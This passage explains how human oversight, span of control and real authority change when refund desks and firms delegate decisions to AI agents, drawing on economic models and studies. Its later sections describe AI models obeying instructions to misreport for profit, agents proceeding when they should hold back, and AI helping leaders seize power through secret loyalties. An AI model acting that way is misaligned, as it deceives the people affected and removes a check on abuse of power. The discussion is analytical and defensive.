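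The refund desk therefore shouldn't rely on clerks' impressions or customers' complaints to learn what its agent gets wrong. A customer who wrongly receives $200 is unlikely to complain. Checking a random sample of finished decisions would find some of these errors, though at a 2% error rate a clerk would have to check an average of 50 decisions to find one.

### Taking over a case

A clerk who takes over a case has an advantage over one who approves or watches the agent's decisions, because the agent has already flagged that something may be wrong. But the clerk must still know how to do the work and must receive the case in time, which was a problem with the emotional escalations at Alibaba.

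Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to step in when something rare and difficult happens. Agents make this worse by producing plans and actions faster than people can follow, so approval becomes a habit.

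Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired reviewers approve anything that sounds fluent, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading. Later reviewers would then have even less information to judge from.

#### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Good experimental evidence shows that people follow wrong advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists put 82% of mammograms in the right category when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

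The evidence on loss of skill is weaker. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that colonoscopy is one of the two areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. AI may therefore improve doctors' work while they use it but make them worse at working without it.

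Neither study involved agents, and Mitchell and colleagues offer an argument rather than a new experiment. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a long plan. Agents are also improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. The higher interruption rate among Anthropic's experienced users is some evidence of adaptation, but it isn't conclusive without a count of missed errors.

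Several of the proposed remedies would suit a refund desk. Clerks could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, which should make them less likely to follow a wrong suggestion but loses some of the time the agent saves. They could also regularly handle ordinary requests without AI, to stay familiar with normal claims.

The shop could also plant known errors among the cases that clerks review. Five planted cases a day would give it 100 in a month of 20 working days, enough to estimate to within about 10 percentage points the share that clerks catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the review.

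### Breast screening in Sweden

One way of combining AI and human review worked well in a large trial. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with an AI-supported method in a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden. An AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas.

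The researchers then followed the women for two years to find cancers that screening had not detected, known as interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
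| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its main goal, which was to show that the AI-supported method was no more than 20% worse.

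The method also reduced the number of readings by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single radiologist. That is an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer, so sorting the scans this way accounts for essentially all of the reduction.

The trial probably succeeded because the AI decided how much attention each scan received, while a radiologist still looked at every one, including those the AI labelled low-risk. The two-year follow-up also let the researchers count missed cancers, whereas studies of approvals and interruptions usually have no comparable way to count misses. The marks on the images could have encouraged over-reliance, as the false suggestions did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but any such effect was too small to cancel the benefits. The trial tested the sorting and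 the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to finding cancers.

The benefit to patients is hard to judge from the higher detection rate alone. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

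Copying this design would be expensive for the refund desk. If one clerk read every request and a second read the riskiest tenth, the shop would need 1,100 readings a day. Swedish screening started with two expert readings of every scan, so it could halve the work and still have a person read each one, whereas a shop that delegates refunds wants most requests handled without a human reader.

### When too many cases arrive at once

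Suppose the shop has five reviewers who can each handle 40 cases a day. Together they can review 200, which is more than enough for the usual 100 escalations. But if the botched product launch raises escalations to 300 a day, the team falls behind by 100 cases each day. After ten days, 1,000 cases are waiting, and a customer with a new request waits about five days. Even if escalations then drop back to 100 a day, the team needs another ten days to clear the backlog.

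The shop could employ eight reviewers, enough for 320 cases, but on a normal day they would have no escalations to handle for more than two thirds of their time. It could let the agent decide the extra 100 cases itself, which at 60% accuracy would cause 40 errors a day. Or the reviewers could spend a third less time on each case and probably make more mistakes. The earlier estimate of $5 for handing back a request therefore holds only while the reviewers have time to spare, because after that every escalation also delays someone else's case.

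An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its cases people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases. The second needed 29.6%, probably because it was better at picking out the cases it would get wrong.

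#### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had a backlog of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests caused delays that added to congestion.

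Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that some traffic signals were dark by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., it said, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops. In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

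The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 robotaxis were in the area.

Many cars met the same unusual condition at the same time, so a team large enough for the average number of requests was too small for that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants worldwide for 3,000 cars as of February 2026. The assistants answer requests from cars and do not monitor them continuously. Their real workload isn't public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven companies that answered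 a US senator's questions disclosed how often their remote assistants step in. The times in the following example are therefore invented. If an answer took one minute, 70 assistants could answer each of the 3,000 cars about once every 43 minutes. If 800 cars in a blackout each asked every five minutes, they would send 160 requests a minute, more than twice what the assistants could answer.

Waiting also does more harm on a road than at a refund desk, because a stopped car can block an ambulance, while an unanswered refund request annoys one customer. So handing a case back to a person is a safe default only if the case can wait.

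Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request confirmation less often. The cars then make more decisions alone in an unusual situation, which is reasonable if the remote workers nearly always confirmed what the cars already planned to do. Waymo describes the original checks as a precaution from its early deployment, but hasn't published how often the workers disagreed with the cars' plans.

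The blackout setting covers only one kind of event. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

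## How much more can one person get decided through agents?

Waymo has about 43 cars for each of its remote assistants, a ratio that works only while the cars rarely need help. Similarly, the number of decisions that agents can make for a person depends largely on how much of her time each case still takes. This number is the first half of her effective authority.

### Passing exceptions up

Economists studied this limit long before AI agents existed. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) argues that hierarchies arise because teaching everyone to solve every problem would be expensive, and it is often hard to tell in advance who can solve a particular one. In Garicano's model, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists, who spend no time on ordinary work.

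In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a later version of the model to data on US lawyers and estimated that working in hierarchies raised the industry's production by at least 30%. The gain could be much larger with agents, because junior lawyers' time is expensive, while a shop can copy agents as often as it needs.

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this kind of model. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, with every difficulty equally likely, so a worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of them. A worker who gets stuck asks an expert. Each question takes up a share h of the expert's working time, even if the expert doesn't know the answer. An expert can therefore support n workers, where

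h × n × (1 − z) = 1

This number is the expert's span of control. It depends on the share of problems that the workers can't solve, so a small improvement in workers who already solve most problems can increase it greatly. Raising z, the share they can solve, from 90% to 95% halves the number of questions they bring to the expert and doubles the span.

### A manager's day

Suppose a manager at the refund desk works 480 minutes a day and takes 12 minutes to decide a request by hand, so she can decide 40 a day. She then brings in agents that settle 90% of requests and pass the other 10% to her. Each exception takes 12 of her 480 minutes, so h is 0.025, and the formula gives a span of 400 requests a day.

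That figure assumes she never looks at the requests her agents settle. If she does, the number she can cover is

requests per day = T ÷ (e × t + (1 − e) × v)

where T is her working time, e is the share of requests that the agents pass up, t is the time she needs for each of those, and v is the average time she spends checking each of the others.

| Arrangement | Her time per request | Requests covered | Requests she decides herself |
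|---|---|---|---|
| She decides everything by hand | 12 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| Agents pass up 10%, no checking | 1.2 minutes | 400 | 40 |
| Agents pass up 10%, she checks one in ten of the rest | 1.29 minutes | 372 | 37 |
| Agents pass up 10%, she checks all the rest | 2.1 minutes | 229 | 23 |
| Agents pass up 30%, she checks all the rest | 4.3 minutes | 112 | 33 |

Each check takes only one minute, but the agents settle so many requests that checking them all reduces the manager's coverage from 400 requests to 229. She gains the most from dropping the checks when the agents pass the fewest requests up to her. With 30% exceptions, dropping them would raise her coverage by only 21 requests, from 112 to 133.

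The share of exceptions can also change overnight, as it did after the botched product launch. If managers check everything, a desk with 1,000 requests a day needs five managers when agents escalate 10% of requests and nine when they escalate 30%.

Even if the agents never passed anything up to her, a manager who spent a minute checking each request could cover no more than 480 in an eight-hour day. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) gives a general version of this limit. In its model, AI reduces the time a manager needs for each subordinate, but only down to a floor. If that floor is a share f of her time, she can never manage more than 1/f subordinates. A fixed duty such as a daily one-hour meeting doesn't create this kind of limit, because it takes the same time however many people or agents she directs.

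The floor represents important decisions where nobody can easily try out the alternatives first, such as an editor's choice to publish a contested story. Farach assumes the floor exists rather than measuring it, and the model is about managers of people. Someone who directs AI agents may have a much lower floor, or none for the easiest cases.

### How checking can narrow the span

The manager covers far more requests with agents than by hand, but a larger shop would compare her with a manager of human clerks. Suppose 20 clerks each work on 40 requests a day, settle 95% of them and pass the rest to their manager, who trusts them enough not to check their work. She covers 800 requests a day. If the shop replaces the clerks with agents that pass up 10%, and she checks everything they settle, she covers only 229. The shop still handles far more requests per employee, since 21 people handled 38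 each and one person now handles 229.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, derive a similar fall from a formal model. In one of the arrangements they study, workers solve a share x of problems alone and ask an AI system for help with the rest. The AI can handle problems up to a share r, and experts handle those beyond it. Experts must also check all the work that the AI guided and correct the share m that is wrong. If t and v are the shares of an expert's time needed for an exception and a check, the span is

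span = 1 ÷ [(1 − r) × t + (r − x) × (v + m × t)]

With no human workers and no errors to correct, x and m are both zero, and this formula reduces to the refund desk's. Errors lower the span further. If the agents made errors on 2% of the requests they settled, and the manager spent 12 minutes correcting each error, she would cover 207 requests a day instead of 229.

In the model, the span falls suddenly when a firm adopts the AI, partly because the firm can then save on wages by hiring people who know less and letting the AI help them. These workers rely on the AI more often, so experts have more work to check.

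The size of the fall depends on the assumptions. With the values Xu and colleagues use to illustrate this arrangement, and an assumed error rate of 10%, the share of problems that workers solve alone drops from 65% to 31%, and the span falls from 3.6 workers per expert to 2.1. The span then widens as the AI improves, but doesn't return to its old level until the AI can handle about 96% of problems. The firm adopts the AI well before then because it saves more on workers' wages than it spends on extra experts.

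Xu and colleagues assume that experts check everything and find every error. The tests of human approval in Claude Code showed that real reviewers do neither, so a real firm may have a wider span and more mistakes.

Evidence from companies is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI while senior employment held steady, which is consistent with narrower spans. Farach cites other studies in which firms that adopted AI removed layers of management, which suggests wider spans. Neither group of studies settles the question, because counts of staff and layers don't show how many cases each expert covers.

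### Who gains from agents that work alone?

Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI, which can do a worker's job or an expert's, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise people. They find that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

Experts gain from autonomous AI because it multiplies the value of knowledge the agents lack. In the model, the earnings of an expert who supports AI agents equal the number of agents times the gap between her knowledge and theirs. At the refund desk, a manager who can solve every request adds 400 × (1 − 0.9), or 40 solved requests a day, to the agents' total. A manager who can solve 95% of requests adds only 20, because she fails on half of the exceptions. If both worked by hand, the first would solve 40 requests a day and the second 38.

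The effect on everyone else depends on how capable the AI is. Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was an expert. With basic AI, the best experts switch to supporting AI agents. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with the agents for routine work and get help from experts who know less than the previous ones did. With advanced AI, the least knowledgeable people can gain because they get cheap help with hard problems. In both cases, people whose knowledge matches the AI's earn less than before.

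Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people solve problems they would otherwise take to an expert, and it doesn't compete with them for routine work. It is also cheap, because it can't be used to earn money without a person. Top experts get less from it because it competes with them as an adviser and doesn't take over any routine work. A rule that limits AI to giving advice would therefore reduce inequality, but total output would be lower than with autonomous AI.

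These results assume there are always more problems than people and AI can handle together, so everyone stays employed. In an extension where computing power is so plentiful that problems run out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. A refund desk is closer to the extension, because it receives only 1,000 requests a day however many agents it has. The model also assumes that an agent asks for help whenever it can't solve a problem. Actual agents often give a wrong answer instead, which makes the span look wider than it should be.

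### Is an exception a good use of the manager's time?

In the 2025 model, passing problems up is worthwhile because an expert answers a question faster than she could do the whole job. The refund manager saves no time this way, since an exception takes her 12 minutes, the same as an ordinary request. Ide and Talamàs (2026) study this situation in *The Turing Valley* and find that a manager who can't build on the agent's partial work should take referrals only if she is more likely to succeed on cases the agent failed than on cases in general.

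Whether she is depends on how much her abilities overlap with the agent's. Suppose the agent can solve 40 of every 100 requests and the manager can solve 60:

| Out of 100 requests | Partly different strengths | Manager can solve everything the agent can |
|---|---|---|
| Both can solve | 20 | 40 |
| Only the agent can solve | 20 | 0 |
| Only the manager can solve | 40 | 20 |
| Neither can solve | 20 | 40 |
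| Manager's success on fresh requests | 60% | 60% |
| Manager's success on requests the agent passes up | 67% (40 of 60) | 33% (20 of 60) |

In the first case, the agent removes many requests that the manager could not have solved, so she solves more in the same time. In the second, it removes only requests that she could have solved and leaves her with the hardest ones. If she and the agent could solve exactly the same requests, she would fail on every request it passed to her.

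A faster handover can make up for this. If the agent collected the order records first and the manager needed only four minutes per exception, she could work through 120 a day. She would solve 40 of them even in the second case, compared with 24 if she spent the day on fresh requests.

The comparison also depends on the manager having fresh requests to handle. At the refund desk the agents take those too, so without exceptions she might be doing some other kind of work. The shop should probably still pass exceptions to her, but it shouldn't expect her to solve them as often as she solves ordinary requests.

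#### When a better agent makes people more valuable

Ide and Talamàs show that an agent can make the manager more useful even when it improves where she is stronger. Suppose that, in the first case above, the agent learns to solve ten of the requests that only the manager could solve and ten that neither could. It now passes up 40 requests instead of 60, and she solves 30 of them. Her success rate rises from 67% to 75% because she spends less time on requests she can't solve.

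This assumes the manager must solve each exception by herself. If she can build on the agent's partial work, the two may already solve some requests together that neither could solve alone. For example, the agent might translate a courier's report that she can't read, and she might judge whether it supports the customer's story. If they could combine their knowledge perfectly, every request in her area of strength that the agent became able to solve alone would be one they had already been solving together, so its progress would always reduce the value of her time.

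Researchers often measure what people contribute as the difference between the success rate of a person working with an AI and that of the AI alone. In the example, this difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30, even though each hour of the manager's time has become more productive.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how much work people get from an agent with each instruction. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, involving about 235,000 people. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

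On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. The agent took about ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a command. When it also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | About 5 | About 12 |
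| Words the agent wrote per instruction | About 600 | About 3,200 |

Much of this difference seems to come from experts doing different kinds of work or using different models. After Anthropic controlled for task type and value, month, the user's occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 40% more actions and 60% more text, compared with 140% and over 400% in the raw figures.

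Experts also succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. When something went wrong, novices gave up without any code in 19% of sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough for a principal to direct an agent well. Being a programmer made less difference. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs.

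The results fit the prediction that agents that work alone are most useful to knowledgeable people, but they are weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. The ratings of expertise and success both came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so people may have looked more expert because their sessions went well. Anthropic also sells the product and couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

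An agent may take 12 actions to carry out one decision, so the figures don't show that an expert gets 12 decisions made per instruction. The study also excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, where each instruction may set off far more work.

### Subordinates who rarely refuse

The formulas for the span of control leave out the possibility that a subordinate will refuse an order, as human clerks sometimes do, particularly if they think the order is wrong. Agents that obey more readily let a principal get more decisions made, including decisions that people would have refused to make.

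*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of cheating in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine an exact rule for each number, about 75% told it to report honestly. Only about 15% did so when they could instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

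The dial let people benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. A shop owner who tells an agent to keep refund costs down gives a similarly vague instruction.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to people and to AI models. One experiment reused the die rolls. In another, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. People followed about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more if they obeyed. The AI models followed about 60% of such instructions in the tax experiment and about 95% in the die-roll experiment.

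Warnings reduced the models' obedience but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the task in question and came at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well. A company would therefore have to foresee each type of dishonesty and write a separate ban for it, and a dishonest principal has no reason to add one.

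The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may refuse more often. The stakes were also low, with at most 60 cents to gain from ten die rolls. When people gave instructions in ordinary language in the die-roll experiment, they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other people to. In the tax experiment, the difference was small. The main risk in these later experiments was that the machines complied with dishonest requests.

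### Losing the power to refuse

One clerk's refusal may not stop a dishonest order, but an order that depends on many clerks has more chances to fail. Without agents, the refund desk needs 25 clerks to handle its 1,000 daily requests. Suppose the owner tells them to reject valid claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting this to the authorities. The chance that at least one reports it is 72%. With agents, the desk has only three managers who could report it, and the chance falls to 14%.

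Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this reasoning to political power in *AI-enabled coups*. In their forum summary, they point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to take part in a coup. If AI systems could do these people's work, a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company might be able to seize power without their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in established democracies.

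The argument is about future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It assumes these systems would be loyal to whoever was in charge. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues are some evidence that AI models obey more readily than people, but misreporting a die roll is very different from helping with a coup.

#### Could the models refuse?

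One reply is that developers can train AI systems to refuse some orders. Davidson suggested on the Future of Life Institute podcast that AI systems should follow the law and their organisation's rules, instead of simply obeying a chief executive or president, and should report suspicious activity to several powerful people. These systems could refuse more dependably than people, because every copy would refuse the same order, and threats to family or offers of promotion would not work on them.

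This would work well against a shop owner, who can't retrain the model, but less well against the head of an AI company, who might be able to train the refusals out, or a government that could force the company to do so. Developers sometimes keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they have trained to carry out any request. One commenter on the Alignment Forum's post about *AI-enabled coups* replied that companies could do useful internal work without such versions, and could create one when a safety test required it and delete it afterwards.

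Davidson and colleagues also want companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person. A drawback of making all copies of a model alike is that a single secret loyalty would affect all of them, whereas twenty-five clerks are unlikely to share one.

#### Could other institutions step in?

People outside an organisation can also check a principal. If the shop rejects a customer's valid claim, the customer can complain to a regulator or sue, whether a clerk or an agent made the decision. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Written instructions to reject valid claims, for example, would help the customer in court.

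Courts and regulators can do this only if their staff remain independent. A ruler who could replace soldiers with AI might also replace investigators and court officials. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set principles for their use of advanced AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one company's leader to control all of a government's agents, but a head of state could still demand obedience from each of them.

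#### Would rivals' agents restore the balance?

A principal who uses agents to get ten times as many decisions made gains little power over rivals who can do the same. If the shop's agents start to reject valid claims, customers' agents could contest every rejection and compare cases to find the pattern. Opposition parties, journalists and courts could also use agents to investigate a government.

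This reply is strongest when everyone has access to similar systems. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a few officials or executives having exclusive access to far more capable AI. They recommend that AI companies share their most advanced systems with several parties. But access might not be enough, because running many agents also takes computing power. A customer with one agent could contest a single refund, but an opposition party with a hundred agents might not keep up with a government that had a million.

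## When does the principal lose control of what is decided?

A principal's effective authority also depends on how many decisions come out as she would have wanted. A refund manager who uses agents to handle 400 requests a day, instead of handling 40 herself, gains little if the agents make decisions she would reject. She has the right to overrule any decision, but rarely has time to find the ones she should overrule.

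### The right to decide and actual control

The distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (actual control) comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

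In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose one project from several that look alike at first. Each can investigate. The boss finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth a share α of B to her on average. She accepts it, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. She can therefore expect

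E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

minus the cost of her own investigation. She has real authority only when she is informed. Otherwise she rubber-stamps the recommendation, and the subordinate has real authority even though she could overrule him.

Suppose the refund manager has formal authority over all 1,000 daily requests but time to investigate only 40, so E is 4%. The agent always makes a recommendation, and 94.2% of its recommendations match what she would have chosen. As a result, 94.4% of the decisions are what she would have wanted, so her investigations add only 0.2 percentage points. After the botched product launch, when only 86.6% of the recommendations match, that share falls to 87.1%. She still has formal authority over every request, but the results depend almost entirely on the agent.

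Aghion and Tirole argue that, besides overload, a principal can lose real authority when decisions are too urgent to investigate or when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. They also argue that the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded, because a boss who oversees many subordinates interferes less, which encourages them to put more effort into finding good projects.

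The formula also shows why a principal would give up control to a good agent. Investigating one more request gains her B × (1 − eα). If the agent always has a recommendation, an investigation is worth 20% of the value of a right decision when 80% of the recommendations match her wishes, but only 2% when 98% match. A sensible principal therefore investigates fewer requests as the agent improves. This does no harm while the agent's choices are good, but if the mix of cases changes, she may be slow to notice because she investigates so few of them.

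Much of the theory is about motivation, which matters less with AI. A human subordinate may recommend a project because it helps his career, and he investigates harder if nobody can overrule him. This extra effort is a major benefit of giving a person formal authority, but an AI agent will look up the order whether or not a manager can overrule it. The parts about overload and urgency still apply, since agents produce more decisions than people do, and faster. The model also assumes that an uninformed subordinate admits it and recommends doing nothing. That is too optimistic for current agents, since the ones Liu and colleagues tested often went ahead when they should have held back.

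### When a better AI makes people try less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a principal who has both an AI and a human employee. The AI finds the principal's favourite option with probability E, at no extra cost. The employee can also find good options, but only with effort.

If the AI has the final say, the employee's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing. That happens less often as the AI improves, so the employee may put in less effort. Employees who have the final say work at least as hard as those who don't, but their effort also falls as the AI improves, because they can rely on its recommendation if they find nothing.

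In a simple version of the model, the cost of effort rises with its square, and an employee working under the AI's authority finds an option with probability 1 − E. If the employee's choice is worth 90% as much to the principal as her own favourite, the principal gets E + (1 − E)² × 0.9 as a share of the ideal result.

| How often the AI finds the answer | How often the employee does | Value to the principal |
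|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 78% |
| 40% | 60% | 72% |
| 60% | 40% | 74% |
| 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

With these numbers, the AI has to find the answer about 89% of the time before the principal is better off than with no AI. Below that level, she may prefer a less reliable AI to a more reliable one, because it keeps the employee working. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic AI", which the principal deliberately biases towards options the employee dislikes. The employee keeps the final say and works harder to avoid falling back on the AI's recommendation.

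The size of the dip depends on how much people reduce their effort as the AI becomes more reliable. The table shows an extreme case, in which each point of AI reliability removes a point of human effort. The Swedish breast-screening trial found no dip in cancer detection. Making the AI worse would be an odd choice for a refund desk, because the agent decides most requests without a clerk. The planted errors suggested earlier could keep clerks alert without causing more mistakes on real requests.

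Some of the assumptions fit current agents well. Running an agent is cheap compared with paying a clerk, and a manager can't easily see how hard a clerk is thinking. But in the basic model the AI either finds the principal's favourite option or finds nothing, everyone knows how often it succeeds, and anyone can verify what it reports. Real agents also recommend wrong answers with confidence. This makes an inattentive clerk a bigger problem than in the basic model, because he fails to catch these wrong answers as well as failing to find good ones himself.

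### When is an imperfectly aligned agent good enough?

Both models assume that the principal knows how far the agent's interests differ from hers, but a shop can't know this exactly about an AI agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats three things as uncertain: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach).

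They first ask when it would be rational for a principal to trust an agent with every possible decision. Even if the agent shares her values, she must trust its judgement completely, which means that whenever she learns it expects an option to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect that too. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. She would have to agree with how the agent ranks every pair of options once she learned exactly what it believes and values. An agent that handles refunds well but puts slightly too much weight on saving money would fail this test, because in some possible decision that extra weight would make it rank two options differently than she would.

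Delegating one type of decision is much easier to justify, since the agent only has to do better than the principal on average across the cases likely to come up. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box or leave it closed. Opening it is equally likely to bring a loss of 5, a gain of 3 or a gain of 8, so she gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob knows more than Alice because he learns one of the amounts that is not in the box. But he values opening it at 4 more than she does half the time and 3 less the other half.

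If Bob decides, Alice gains about 1.92 on average, less than the 2 or so she gains by deciding herself, so she should keep the decision. If he had her values, she would gain 2.33 and should delegate. Bob's extra knowledge thus raises her average gain by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42. Misalignment hurts her only when it changes a decision. If his valuations differed from hers by less than 1 in either direction, he would make the same choices as someone who shared her values, and she would lose nothing.

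Greater reach can make delegation worthwhile even when the agent is no wiser. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five. His two extra boxes always contain a gain, so the average result rises from 0.67 to 1.9 if she delegates to him. Greater reach can also harm the principal, since an agent might send 5,000 payments in a minute, which a clerk typing them in by hand can't do.

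Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides always maximise their expected benefit, but concede that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems. They argue that deciding how far to trust a less predictable agent can only be harder.

### 400 decisions with 28 errors

Suppose the refund manager decides 40 requests a day by hand and gets 2 wrong. Through agents she covers 400 requests, of which 28 come out wrong. Her error rate rises from 5% to 7%, but she now gets 372 correct decisions instead of 38. If a correct decision is worth v and an error costs L, delegation is better when

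372v − 28L > 38v − 2L

This simplifies to 334v > 26L, so delegation is better as long as the loss from an error is less than about 12.8 times the value of a correct decision.

| Cost of an error, if a correct decision is worth 1 | Net value by hand | Net value with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 344 |
| 10 | 18 | 92 |
| 15 | 8 | −48 |

At the $100 per error assumed earlier, the manager should delegate if a correct decision is worth more than about $7.80.

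This calculation assumes that nobody would otherwise decide the other 360 requests. If the shop could hire nine clerks as careful as the manager, the ten of them would make 20 errors a day, eight fewer than the agents. The agents' eight extra errors would cost a little over $800 a day, while the clerks would cost $1,800 a day at the $5 per request used earlier, so the agents would probably still be the better choice.

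The calculation also assumes that every error costs the same. If one of the 28 errors cost $10,000 and the others $100 each, a correct decision would have to be worth more than about $37 for delegation to pay. A few very large errors can therefore matter more than the error rate, and an agent with wide access can make errors of that size.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

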